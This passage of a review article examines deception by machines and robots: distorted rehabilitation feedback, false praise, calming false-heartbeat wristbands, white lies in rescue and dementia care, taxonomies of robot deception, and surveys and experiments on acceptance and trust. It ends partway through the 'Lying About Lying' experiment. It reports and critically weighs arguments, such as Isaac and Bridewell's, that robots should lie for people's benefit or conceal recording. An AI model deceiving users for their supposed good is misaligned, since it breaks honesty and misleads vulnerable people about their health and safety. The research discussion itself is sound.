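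People also use settings like Facebook's "Friends Only" to decide what is safe to share. Facebook still passed data to outside apps that users' friends used, and a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. A user who trusted the setting could have posted something they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and correcting the display later would not have made it private again.

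## False feedback about a person's own performance or body

Some systems give people a false number or signal about their own performance or body to make them try harder or feel calmer. Most of the research on trying harder used a rehabilitation robot at Carnegie Mellon University, which showed people that they were pushing less hard, or moving less far, than they were.

### A robot that under-reports effort

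Bambi Brewer, Roberta Klatzky and Yoky Matsuoka developed the system in the early 2000s for people with weak hands after a stroke or brain injury. These patients often do less than they could. According to *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007), they may have settled into old habits, expect the exercise to be too difficult or fear failing at it.

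The method relies on people's tendency to repeat their last performance. According to *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, someone who sees a lower result than last time will work until the screen shows the previous result again. Suppose a bar reaches its usual height when a patient pushes with 2 newtons, about the weight of a large apple. If the software rescales the bar so that the same height takes 2.2 newtons, the patient pushes 10% harder and sees the bar at its usual height.

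False visual feedback fails if patients notice that the screen doesn't match what their fingers are doing. Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005), in *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, therefore measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can reliably perceive. It was surprisingly large, and larger still in older people and in one patient with a brain injury. The visual feedback also accounted for 99% of the variation in people's ratings of their own effort, even when the screen was wrong.

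Distortion that grows gradually can go well beyond the just noticeable difference. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004) found in *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* that elderly people raised their force by 72.5% in response to such distortion. According to the Carnegie Mellon page, young people raised theirs by 30%, and neither group detected the distortion.

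| Group | Just noticeable difference, force | Just noticeable difference, finger movement | Rise in force under distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 19.7% | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| Aged 61 to 80 | 31.0% | 16.1% | 72.5% |
| One patient with a brain injury | 46.0% | 45.0% | 97.7% |

An elderly person who started at 2 newtons and increased their force by 72.5% would end at 3.45 newtons. If the bar on the screen still showed 2 newtons, it would understate the force by about 42%.

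The evidence that this helps patients recover is much weaker. *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006) describes three patients who trained for six weeks. All three could do more than the assessment at the start of each session indicated, and all three had better hand function at the end. One patient with a brain injury did not notice distortion of up to 92%, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute. But with only three patients, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the altered feedback rather than from six weeks of exercise.

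Supple and Brewer (2011), in *Preliminary investigation into the effects of visual feedback distortion*, tested ten people an average of 11 years after a stroke. Distorting the visual feedback significantly affected how far they could move the elbow, but the similar trend at the wrist could have been due to chance. The study measured movement only under distortion and did not test a course of treatment.

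A better-controlled trial tested a related method, which exaggerates patients' mistakes instead of understating their strength. In *Does visual error augmentation offer advantages during bimanual therapy in individuals poststroke?*, Celian, Puzzi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 38 stroke survivors into two groups. In nine sessions over three weeks, both groups practised balancing a virtual ball on a tray held in two hands. For one group, the display magnified the weaker hand's vertical error by a factor of 1.3. Scores on a 66-point test of arm movement rose by an average of 2.2 points, well short of the 5.2 that clinicians consider meaningful. The trial did not show that the distorted display worked better than the truthful one. The same laboratory had found an advantage in earlier trials in which a robot also pushed the arm, so the physical force may matter more than the false picture.

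### Whether patients need to be deceived

Brewer (2006), in *CMU RI Thesis Oral*, also describes an honest alternative, "visual progression", which is truthful feedback that emphasises gradual improvement and encourages more of it. The three patients were willing and able to improve by following distortion or progression. This weakens the argument that patients will try harder only if they believe a false reading, though a comparison among three people could easily miss a real advantage for distortion.

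Distorted feedback may not require complete secrecy. *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006) reports that people's movements still changed when they knew beforehand that the display might be distorted. The changes also persisted when the screen suddenly went blank, which suggests that people's sense of the right movement had shifted along with the display.

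In Kim and Mugisha's *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait* (2014), nine healthy adults walked on a treadmill while two bars showed the length of their left and right steps. They knew that the right bar would exaggerate by up to 16%, and had been told to keep their steps even. But at the strongest distortion, their left steps were 4.3% longer than their right, and they said afterwards that they had not noticed any change. The effect was smaller than in an earlier group who did not know about the distortion, so hiding the distortion seems to strengthen the effect. If patients respond as healthy walkers do, a therapist who explained the display would probably lose only part of the effect.

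The false reading becomes more dangerous when a patient uses it to decide whether to continue treatment. Carnegie Mellon's researchers hoped to help chronic patients who might become discouraged after a long period with little improvement. Yet a patient who gets steadily stronger while the bar stays at the same height also sees no progress after weeks of work. They could reasonably conclude that the treatment has failed and stop, even though it is working.

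A patient might also use the bar to judge when to rest. Because people's sense of effort follows the screen closely, someone with a sore joint could push much harder than they intended and believe they had been careful. A therapist who copied the displayed figures into the patient's notes would also mislead whoever decided how much more treatment to pay for.

These mistakes are avoidable, because the robot has to measure the true force to distort it. In Celian and colleagues' trial, each session began and ended with a block of truthful feedback in which the researchers assessed movement. A clinic could do the same and tell patients that only those blocks measure their progress.

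### Praise for wrong answers

Shim and Arkin, in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tried the opposite approach and made people think they were doing better than they were. They recruited 34 older adults, with an average age of 69, for an exercise modelled on the daily tasks of people with Parkinson's disease. Participants sorted six kinds of pill into weekly boxes. At ten unpredictable moments, they heard a recorded string of letters and had to name the third from the end, such as Q in "L K H C Q T R".

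Each participant did the exercise twice, once with the robot Nao and once with a screen. Nao made a happy gesture after a right answer and a sad one after a wrong answer, while the screen turned green or red. Half got honest feedback throughout. The other half could get a happy gesture or a green screen for wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes. On average, the robot falsely praised each deceived participant about twice.

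The praise did not improve participants' memory. With the robot, deceived participants answered 5.33 questions out of ten correctly, compared with 6.6 for those told the truth. Shim and Arkin report a p value of 0.5, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. But the averages and variances they report would normally give a p value below 0.05, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint. If the p value is wrong, the deceived group actually did worse.

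Deceived participants reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006) during the exercise. Shim and Arkin interpret this as a sign that deception made people more engaged, but the lower effort ratings could equally mean that they were less engaged. Participants rated how hard they had worked to reach their level of performance. People who believe they are doing well may find a task easy, or they may stop trying so hard, which for Brewer's patients would have meant that the deception had failed.

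Whether less frustration counts as a benefit depends on why someone is doing the task. It is the whole point of a pastime. In rehabilitation it could matter a great deal if frustrated patients give up and contented ones come back next week, but this experiment did not follow anyone for long enough to find out. Someone who sorts their own medicine mostly needs the right pills in the right boxes, and feeling good about a mistake is no help with that. (The published accuracy scores cover the memory questions, not the pills.)

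Participants could also use the feedback to predict their pay, which they believed depended on their score. Those who sorted quickly enough would get $15 if they missed no more than one question, $10 if they missed fewer than three, and otherwise $5. Deceived participants missed 4.66 on average, but the feedback marked about 1.93 of those as correct, so they saw fewer than three mistakes. A typical deceived participant could therefore have expected $10 for a performance worth $5. Nobody lost money, because the pay scale was also untrue and everyone received the maximum.

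A patient at home would have more at stake. Someone who has begun to forget things might take a robot's approval as evidence that they can manage their tablets alone or needn't mention the lapses to a doctor. A patient who thought the exercises had worked might stop them too soon. The robot's manner could make this worse, since participants rated its feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's, at 4.42 out of 5 against 4.02. One participant said that with the robot "there was a sense of wanting to please".

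### A slow pulse on the wrist

People judge how they feel partly from what their bodies seem to be doing, so a racing heart can make a nervous person more nervous. EmotionCheck (Costa et al., 2016) is a wristband that uses this tendency to calm people by giving them false feedback of a slow heart rate. In an experiment with 67 people, those who received this feedback stayed less anxious than the control group.

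Costa describes a later system, BoostMeUp, which 72 people wore while taking mathematics tests under pressure. Vibrations that imitated a slow heartbeat lowered anxiety and improved scores, while fast ones had the opposite effects. Unlike Shim and Arkin's robot, the slow vibrations improved performance as well as comfort.

It is not clear that people have to mistake the vibration for their own pulse. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017) tested a wristband called doppel on 52 people who had five minutes to prepare a speech about the use of animals in research. All of them thought the device was measuring their blood pressure. For 25 of them it vibrated with a double beat, about 20% slower than their resting heart rate. For the rest, the experimenter switched it off after ten seconds.

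Anxiety rose in both groups, but to only 38.1 on a scale from 20 to 80 among those who felt the slow beat, compared with 47.0 among the others. Skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that increases with sweating, also rose less in the slow-beat group. Azevedo and colleagues distinguish this from false heart-rate feedback, because the vibration was not presented as the wearer's own heartbeat. A slow rhythm may be soothing in itself, as slow music is. The cover story about blood pressure was still a deception, but it was meant to keep participants' expectations from affecting the results, and buyers of the finished product choose the speed themselves.

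Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes doppel. Their experiment compared an active device with one that was switched off, so it could not show whether the rhythm mattered or whether any gentle vibration would have the same effect. Bartlett, Frings and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Doppel’s impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*, made a stricter comparison over eight weeks. One group of young adults wore a device that vibrated in response to their heart rate, and the other, according to the review *Wearables in ADHD*, felt fixed patterns. Anxiety fell and focus improved in both groups, and the vibrations linked to heart rate showed no advantage. The 49 participants may have improved because of the vibration, because they expected to, or because eight weeks had passed.

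Inverse quotes a study in which people cycled while listening to false feedback about their heart rate. A faster beat made the ride feel harder, but a slower one did not make it feel easier. The researchers called this "reassuring", since it is dangerous not to notice one's own effort. The finding may not apply beyond cycling, because Brewer's participants rated their effort largely by what a false screen showed them.

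Feeling calmer also doesn't mean that the heart has slowed. In the doppel experiment, heart rates rose during the preparation, with no detectable difference between the groups. The device vibrated at an average of 58 beats a minute, while participants' resting heart rates averaged 76. A participant who mistook the vibration for their pulse would have underestimated their heart rate by about 18 beats a minute on average, even before the stress began.

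That error hardly matters to someone preparing a speech, but it could matter to a heart patient whose doctor has told them to stop exercising above a certain heart rate, or to someone with an anxiety disorder who takes a steady pulse as a sign that they can safely stop their medication. Even a participant who believed the cover story might have gone home assuming that somebody would have told them if their blood pressure were high.

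Healthy people make such decisions too. Carnes (2026) notes in *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables “Unproductive”?* that popular wearables give endurance athletes predictions about their recovery and fitness. A falsely encouraging prediction could lead a runner with a fever to do a hard session. A calming wristband can avoid the problem by vibrating slowly while its screen shows the wearer's true heart rate. Showing the true rate would only slightly weaken the calming effect if the rhythm soothes people whether or not they think it is their own.

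## Robots that tell white lies

Rehabilitation machines and calming wristbands mislead people through one signal that designers choose in advance. A robot that talks and gestures can mislead people in many more ways, and some roboticists want robots to decide when to deceive. They argue that rescuers, teachers and nurses already deceive people to help them, so robots that share this work may need to as well.

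### Rescue, teaching and care

Shim and Arkin (2015) of Georgia Tech suggest in *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue* that a rescue robot might have to deceive a panicking victim to calm them down or win their cooperation. They point out that human rescuers sometimes do this by understating how badly someone is hurt. Most research on rescue robots is about helping the rescuers, and Shim and Arkin complain that few studies consider the victim.

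A soothing lie could still cause harm. Someone trapped under a wall who believes their crushed leg is only bruised might try to pull it free. If a doctor is ten minutes away, telling them so might calm them as well as the lie would.

Arkin suggests in IEEE Spectrum's *Robots learn deceptive behaviors from squirrels* that a robot teacher's deception might help people learn. Shim and Arkin support this with the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them. The effect is a poor fit because the researchers in the original study misled the teachers, rather than the pupils who were supposed to benefit, about which pupils were about to make rapid progress. Shim and Arkin also cite a closer example, an experiment by Matsuzoe and Tanaka in which a deceptive robot assistant improved children's learning.

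Dementia care provides the strongest case for robots that tell white lies, because carers already deceive people regularly. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) observe in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that carers often need misdirection or white lies to provide necessary care without causing distress or loss of dignity. They ask whether robots that assist these carers should deceive people too.

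In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin questions whether good intentions justify giving a robot the capacity to deceive at all, and asks how anyone could ensure that it deceived only where its designers intended. At the time, he knew of no guidelines for researchers.

### Eight types of robot deception

*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim and Arkin, 2013) classifies robot deception by whether the robot deceives a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot, whether the deception benefits the robot or whoever it deceives, and whether it works through the robot's body or its behaviour. These three distinctions give eight types of deception.

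| Who is deceived | Who benefits | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Robot | Body | A soft robot changes colour to match its surroundings |
| Human | Robot | Behaviour | A robot outwits a human opponent with an unexpected move |
| Human | The human | Body | A robot cat's fur makes it pass for a living pet (hypothetical) |
| Human | The human | Behaviour | A rehabilitation robot understates a patient's effort |
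| Non-human | Robot | Body | A robot's paint hides it from another robot's camera (hypothetical) |
| Non-human | Robot | Behaviour | A robot misleads another robot in a game of hide-and-seek |
| Non-human | The one deceived | Body | A robot hen's warm body settles orphaned chicks (hypothetical) |
| Non-human | The one deceived | Behaviour | A robot sheepdog steers a flock |

Shim and Arkin want social robots to use only other-oriented deception, which benefits the person deceived. But it can be hard to say who benefits. They class the sheepdog's deception as other-oriented, though the farmer presumably gains more than the sheep. The taxonomy also has no separate place for a robot's owner or manufacturer. For example, a shop gains a good deal when its robot flatters customers into buying expensive coats, even though the robot itself gains nothing.

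Shim and Arkin have also worked on how a robot could choose a deception. Shim's *Robot Deception* describes a model that covers motive, method and opportunity, as Adar and colleagues' framework does. The robot starts with a truthful action and creates deceptive alternatives by omitting information or adding false information. If the truthful action is to hold up three fingers, for example, the robot can keep its hand down or hold up two. It then chooses by consulting a record of whether each action helped or harmed the person in earlier situations, which requires someone to have already decided what counts as help.

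Under an older rule from Arkin's group, deception is most warranted when two parties depend heavily on each other and their interests conflict most. This makes sense for a robot hiding from an enemy but would be troubling in a care home. A patient who refuses treatment depends on the carer and is in conflict with them, so deception would be warranted under the rule just when the patient objects most strongly.

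### Fake feelings and hidden cameras

Danaher classifies robot deception by what the false signal is about. For Danaher, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks people's normal expectations of it, and doing so serves a further purpose of the robot or of someone behind it. To judge such a deception, people need to ask whose purpose it serves, a question that Shim and Arkin's taxonomy leaves open for the shop's robot.

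External-state deception misrepresents something in the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might mislead a patient about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. Danaher thinks the ordinary ethics of human deception covers these cases. Most white lies are of this type, including telling someone that their daughter will visit soon.

In superficial-state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state it lacks, as when it looks sad while delivering bad news. In hidden-state deception, it conceals a capacity or inner state it has. Danaher borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording them.

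Danaher argues that superficial-state deception is usually not deception. Nobody can see into another person's mind, so people judge whether a partner loves them by what the partner says and does. Danaher sees no good reason to let facts about biology or brains outweigh this evidence. Some people with very little brain tissue behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is therefore entitled to treat its care as genuine.

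Danaher calls this view "ethical behaviourism". It is a claim about evidence and leaves open whether the robot feels anything. The behaviour counts as evidence only if it is complete and consistent. Painted eyes, for example, do not show that a robot can see, because the robot cannot answer when someone asks what they are wearing.

The weak point in Danaher's argument is that a robot's engineers have evidence about the robot that a spouse never has about their partner. If the engineers wrote a rule that plays a sad gesture whenever a message contains bad news, they know why the robot looks sad. Danaher could reply that human sadness has a mechanism too, but engineers who choose a gesture because it makes users feel cared for give users a reason to discount it. Checking whether behaviour is complete and consistent also takes memory and persistence, which many people with dementia no longer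 have.

Danaher treats hidden-state deception much more severely, and considers it a form of betrayal when it harms a close relationship. The argument relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, and thick relations, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Companies sell some robots as companions, and a robot that shares someone's days and jokes may come to have a thick relation with them. If it secretly sends recordings to an advertiser, it betrays that person. A robot barista that did the same would be doing something wrong, but its customers would have no friendship to lose. (People surveyed about the three types also objected most to the hidden camera, according to Tech4Future.)

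Danaher acknowledges an irony in this argument. A robot can betray a friendship only if the friendship was real, so its displays of affection cannot have been fake from the start. That condition seems too strict. Victims of romance fraud feel betrayed because the fraudster invited their trust and then abused it, even though the fraudster never loved them. A robot's fake affection could likewise be a betrayal.

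In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) argues that superficial-state and hidden-state deception are hard to separate, because people infer what is inside a robot from what they see on the outside. A robot that fakes pain conceals that nothing can hurt it, and one that holds its chin as if thinking about a question conceals its ability to answer at once. Sætra concludes that both types are deception and that either can be betrayal.

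The chin-holding robot is a good counterexample, since one gesture both fakes a struggle and hides a real ability. The pain example is less convincing. Every false claim conceals the truth it contradicts, so this alone cannot show that the two types are equally serious. A hidden camera can harm someone who doesn't know about it, whereas a robot's immunity to pain probably can't. But superficial signals can do harm without any hidden capacity. A widow loses something she values if she gives up her weekly card game because her robot seems lonely without her.

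Sætra prefers to classify deceptions by their effect on the person. In full deception, someone believes the robot is a human, an animal or something else that it is not. In partial deception, they know it is a robot but can't help reacting as though it were alive. Partial deception need not involve a false belief. Someone who winces when a robot dog falls downstairs may know that it feels nothing, in which case they have not been deceived under the definition used here.

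### Whether robots need to be able to lie

In a 2017 book chapter, Alistair Isaac, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, and Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that robots need to be able to deceive. As they explained it to Gizmodo and as Danaher summarises it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conversation has standing norms, such as "be truthful" and "be polite".
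2. A more important norm or goal can override the norm of truthfulness. Isaac and Bridewell call such a goal an ulterior motive, and count speech as deceptive when it breaks a standing norm to serve one.
3. Some ulterior motives are good, so people should judge a deception by its goal and not by whether the statement is true.
4. People need well-meant deceptions to get along with each other. They praise a colleague's haircut, for instance, or feign interest in a colleague's football team.
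5. A robot that is to fit into human society must therefore be able to deceive.

A robot that tells white lies would need to represent what other people believe and want, the norms that usually apply, and the motives that can override them. Detecting lies would require the same abilities. When a car dealer claims that high mileage means a car will last, a listener has to ask whether the dealer believes it and what the dealer gains by saying it.

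This is a reasonable case for robots that understand deception, but understanding deception doesn't give them permission to use it. A bank's fraud investigator needs to know how to write a convincing forged email, but has no right to send one to a customer.

Isaac's strongest example is a murderer who asks a robot where to find a victim. A robot that can lie might send the murderer the wrong way, while an honest one can only stay silent. Most people would permit that lie, but it benefits the victim rather than the murderer who believes it, so it does not show that a robot may lie to someone in its care for that person's own good.

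People can often be kind without deceiving anyone. In an example from the chapter, someone asks a friend's opinion of their poem, and the friend replies, "you must have put a lot of work into it". Isaac and Bridewell regard this as an evasion that stays within the normal standards of conversation. If a robot could learn to be that tactful, it would need to lie less often than the fourth premise suggests.

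White lies also work differently when a robot tells them. Isaac argues that a compliment on a haircut shows that the speaker cares about the other person, whether or not the speaker likes the haircut. Whether a robot cares is in doubt, so its compliment may create two false beliefs, that it likes the haircut and that it cares. White lies have drawbacks even between people. Sætra points out that someone who always praises a partner's clothes becomes useless as a judge of them, and the partner may want an honest opinion before a job interview.

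Bridewell responds to the general fear of lying robots by arguing that people don't have to believe what they hear. People usually assess a claim by its source, context and content before accepting it. This gives some protection to a healthy adult talking to a car dealer, but much less to someone with dementia, who may be unable to assess the claim or remember why they doubted it yesterday.

Justifying a particular lie is not enough to justify building a robot that can lie, because the robot keeps that ability afterwards, when it may be working for someone else or talking to a different patient. Isaac answers that a lying robot is as safe as a lying human if it has some equivalent of a person's ability to judge right and wrong. On this view, whether a robot should be allowed to lie depends on its moral judgement, which its skill at lying does not establish.

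### The bus stop and carers' everyday lies

Shim and Arkin cite the fake bus stop in Düsseldorf as a model of other-oriented deception. The stop also benefits the care home, since a resident who wanders into the city can set off a police search, according to Pacific Standard. In Danaher's terms, the fake stop is external-state deception, because the sign misrepresents where buses stop.

The bus stop also turns the resident's decision to go home into a way of keeping them where they are. But the alternative may be a locked door, which restricts them more and may upset them more. If they wait calmly for twenty minutes and then come in for coffee, they have probably lost little. If they wait every afternoon and are distressed each time the bus fails to come, the care home might do better to send someone out for a walk with them.

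The stop misleads only people who are already looking for a bus. A robot that announced at breakfast that the bus home would leave at four could make someone who had been content start thinking about leaving.

Carers draw similar distinctions. Wang and colleagues describe a hierarchy proposed by Dresser. It starts with distracting a person or going along with a belief they already have, such as that the carer is their office assistant, and ends with telling them an outright lie. Dresser reserves outright lies for protecting someone from physical or psychological harm when nothing else will work.

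One man's wife became upset every time he said goodbye, so he began telling her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. If he does come back that afternoon, the belief she relies on is true, and she is wrong only about where he has been. Other carers tell people their family is coming soon, to persuade them to wash or get dressed. That lie is riskier, because someone may refuse lunch or sit by the window all day waiting for visitors who are not coming.

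The husband can watch his wife's face and change his story if it stops working. A robot would have to detect her distress and keep track of what everyone else had told her. If a nurse explained that her husband was in hospital and the robot said an hour later that he was out shopping, she might be more frightened than if she had heard only the truth.

Researchers generally conclude that deception in dementia care should protect a person's dignity, suit their cognitive abilities and take account of whether they might recover. In some studies, people with dementia have given their views, but mainly by reflecting on deception after it happened.

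### What studies of robots in dementia care found

Wang and colleagues' 26 studies covered 558 people with dementia and 21 robots. Only seven studies described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. Four of these clearly identified it as a robot, one treated it as a human baby, and two left unclear what it was. In one of those two, the robot, Sanne, was called a floor cleaner in seven introductions, a cat in six and "it" in five.

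Thirteen studies reported what staff, relatives or researchers said about the robot during the sessions. They gave neutral or truthful explanations in eight studies and encouraged the illusion that the robot was alive in five, for instance by asking whether a robot cat was breathing. Someone also got a person out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting for them. None of the 26 studies reported telling participants the truth afterwards, although some researchers may have done so without mentioning it.

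Many studies described better moods, less loneliness and more conversation, but only nine measured psychological or social changes with numbers. Few of the measured improvements were statistically significant. One study found more signs of pleasure, another found fewer delusions and less agitation, and a third found greater alertness. The review describes no comparison between people who thought a robot was alive and people who knew it was a machine, so it can't show whether the false belief contributed to these benefits or whether a soft, responsive object would have been enough.

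False beliefs sometimes caused distress. Some people heard a robot cat's meow as a request for something and became upset when they couldn't provide it. One person screamed and went looking for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. Staff who had encouraged the belief that the dog was alive would have found it harder to explain where it had gone.

Wang and colleagues recommend that carers mention some of a robot's functions when they introduce it, such as the sensors in its whiskers, without going into technical detail. If someone then takes it for an animal, carers can go along with the belief but should not actively encourage it. Going along without encouraging can be difficult. When one woman asked whether the robot seal Paro was a seal, her child asked in reply whether she knew where it had come from. "I wonder maybe somewhere cold?" she said. The child's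 question was not a lie, but it may have strengthened her false belief.

The review also suggests keeping some machine-like features, such as a hard plastic surface, so that people can notice what they are holding. This might make a robot less comforting if the comfort depends on the illusion. But one resident, who greeted the robot Sanne as a little dog, stroked it and noticed that it was "hard on top", still thought it looked really cute.

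## What people accept, and what happens to their trust

Researchers have studied reactions to deceptive robots in surveys, where they describe a deception and ask people whether they approve, and in experiments, where they deceive people and measure how they respond. The surveys show that people accept some well-meant lies. Most of the experiments are small, and the lies in them often help nobody, so their results apply more to deception in general than to benevolent deception.

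### Approval of three deceptions

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, one for each of Danaher's three types of deception. In the external-state story, a robot tells a woman whose husband has died that he is coming home. The woman has Alzheimer's disease, according to George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025). In the superficial-state story, a robot in a home goods shop says it is in pain while helping a worker move something heavy. The worker tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take its place. In the hidden-state story, a robot housekeeper secretly records the guests in a rented holiday home.

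| What the robot did | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who offered a common justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to Maria about her husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% |
| Pretended to be in pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% |
| Recorded guests in secret | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% |

People found the lie to Maria and the fake pain about equally deceptive, but their average approval differed by 62 points, so they evidently weren't judging the robots by deceptiveness alone. Those who defended the lie to Maria mostly said that it prevented harm or spared her feelings, which fits Emma Levine's research on lies between people. The question was how people would justify the robot's behaviour, which somewhat encouraged them to excuse it. Even so, 58 people said that nothing could justify the secret recording, compared with 10 for the lie to Maria.

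People disagreed a lot about Maria's robot. The average rating was mildly favourable, but the standard deviation was 59.4 points, so many people must have disapproved of the lie.

We also cannot tell whether people were reacting to the type of deception or to the story. Each type appeared in only one story, as Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, and the stories differed in other ways. The lie was meant to comfort Maria, whereas the fake pain left somebody else to carry a heavy object, and the recording served the owner of the house. People might well approve of a robot that hid its ability to monitor a frail tenant's breathing and called an ambulance if the breathing stopped. They would probably condemn a robot that lied to Maria about the state of her roof to sell her a new roof. People may have judged each deception by who gained from it, which fits the results at least as well as the idea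 that they were ranking Danaher's types.

Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. About 80% of those who read about the secret recording named someone, usually the owner. But 79% of those who read about Maria blamed only the robot, even though some had remarked that it was just following its programming. If patients' families react the same way, a company could escape blame for a lie it designed its robot to tell.

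The participants were 37 years old on average and finished the study in under five minutes. They did not have to answer Maria themselves when she asked where her husband was. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Rosero describes such findings as a baseline that further experiments can confirm or dispute, and expects live or simulated encounters with robots to reveal more.

### Pills, swimming and board games

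Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, ran three online surveys of American adults in early 2023 about deceptions meant to help someone learn. The deceiver was a person in the first survey (86 people) and a robot in the second (82). The third (78) repeated the robot version with videos of most of the situations.

In one situation, which resembles Shim and Arkin's experiment, an instructor can give false encouragement to a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end. In the other two, an opponent in the board game Connect 4 can play badly on purpose, or overlook cheating, so that a child or a 70-year-old wins.

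| Situation | Answers accepting deception by a person | By a robot, text only | By a robot, survey with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child jumping into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video of this one) |
| Connect 4 with an older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Connect 4 with a child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers opposed deception over pills, and the most common reason was that a mistake with medicine could kill someone. People were much more accepting of deception in the board game, where it could do little harm. Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that risk matters, though they warn that the situations differ in other ways too. The percentages count answers rather than people. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about pills, and the statistical tests treat these answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than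 they are.

False praise for sorting tablets is more worrying than the praise for wrong memory answers in Shim and Arkin's experiment, because believing it could lead someone to take the wrong tablets.

The evidence about age is weaker than the evidence about risk. When the learner was calm and doing well, people were more willing to deceive the child than the older adult. In the first survey, 26 people would deceive only the child and 7 only the older adult, and both robot surveys showed the same pattern. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting pills, so the difference may come from the task rather than age. A confident child may still need encouragement to jump, while an adult who sorts pills well hardly needs false encouragement. When both learners were frustrated, the surveys showed no clear difference.

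The board game is a fairer test of the effect of age, because the child and the older adult were doing the same thing. Only two of its nine comparisons suggested a difference, and those differences were in opposite directions. People's reasons did vary with the player's age. Some thought it patronising to let a 70-year-old win, while others worried that a child who always wins will never learn to lose. Both objections cast doubt on whether the deception helps the player at all.

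Melo Cruz and colleagues also conclude that people judge deception by robots and by humans similarly, but their figures leave room for doubt. For letting a child win, acceptance was 20 percentage points lower when the opponent was a robot, and for the pills it was 10 points lower. They report that rejection of a robot's deception in the board game rose from 37% to 62% when people saw videos. However, the counts of individual answers show a rise of only about four points, from 45% to 49%, so the evidence that the videos changed people's judgments is weak.

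### What deceived people notice

*Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), covers 16 studies of how people respond to deceptive robots. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.) The studies had 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The reviewers did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, from trust to exercise repetitions.

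Trust usually fell after deception. In one experiment with 14 adults, a robot made a mistake, denied it and blamed its human partner. Participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game and rated it as less kind, though no less intelligent. In another, 37 people played a memory card game with a robot, and those who got wrong suggestions trusted it less than those who got honest help. It is sensible to trust any source less after bad advice, so this result doesn't show that the misled players resented being lied to, or even knew they had been.

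People can mistake a robot's lie for a fault. In an experiment with 73 students, a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors, either by changing its hand after seeing the student's or by announcing the wrong result. Students who saw it change its hand called this cheating and described the robot as though it had planned to win. Those who heard the false result more often blamed an error or bad design. Both groups found the cheating robot more engaging than an honest one.

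The review's closest example of a benevolent deception that people later discovered is a whack-a-mole game with 24 students. A robot refereed, and in some rounds it secretly evened out the wins. Among the players who had responded within half a second (a full second in a stronger version), it gave the win to whoever had lost most. Players struggled to tell these rounds from rounds refereed honestly, and those who thought they had slow reactions found the balanced game more appealing. When they learned what the robot had done, they were no less willing to play again.

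This is encouraging, but very little was at stake. The faster players also lost wins they had earned, so the deception benefited some of the people it misled at the expense of others. A student can easily accept losing a point at whack-a-mole, but one who had practised for a tournament because of their wins in the game would have more reason to complain.

Some deceptions produced the behaviour their designers wanted. People did more exercise repetitions with a robot that said how pleased it was to work with them, or claimed to share their preferences about exercise, than with one that didn't make conversation. Most considered the chatty robots either not deceptive or acceptably so. But the comparison can't show that people exercised more because they held a false belief about the robot's feelings, since friendly conversation may motivate people whether or not they believe it.

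Esposito and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that exaggerated praise led to more effort or persistence. The false praise in their review came from Shim and Arkin's robot, and the participants it deceived performed no better and reported less effort. After that experiment, Shim and Arkin asked participants whether robots should be allowed to deceive. Participants found general statements hard to judge, and became only slightly more accepting when the question named a setting such as medicine or search and rescue.

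### A false warning about police

In *Lying About Lying*, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) tested what a robot should say after someone catches it lying. Participants drove a simulated car to take a dying friend to hospital. As they set off, a robotic assistant told them it had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit of 20 miles an hour, or the journey would take much longer. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police and asked the robot why it had given them false information.

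The robot gave each participant one of five replies:

- a plain apology for deceiving them
- an emotional apology that begged forgiveness for deceiving them
- an apology explaining that the robot had lied because it feared they would drive recklessly
- the words "I am sorry", with no mention of deception
- no apology, only a statement that they had arrived

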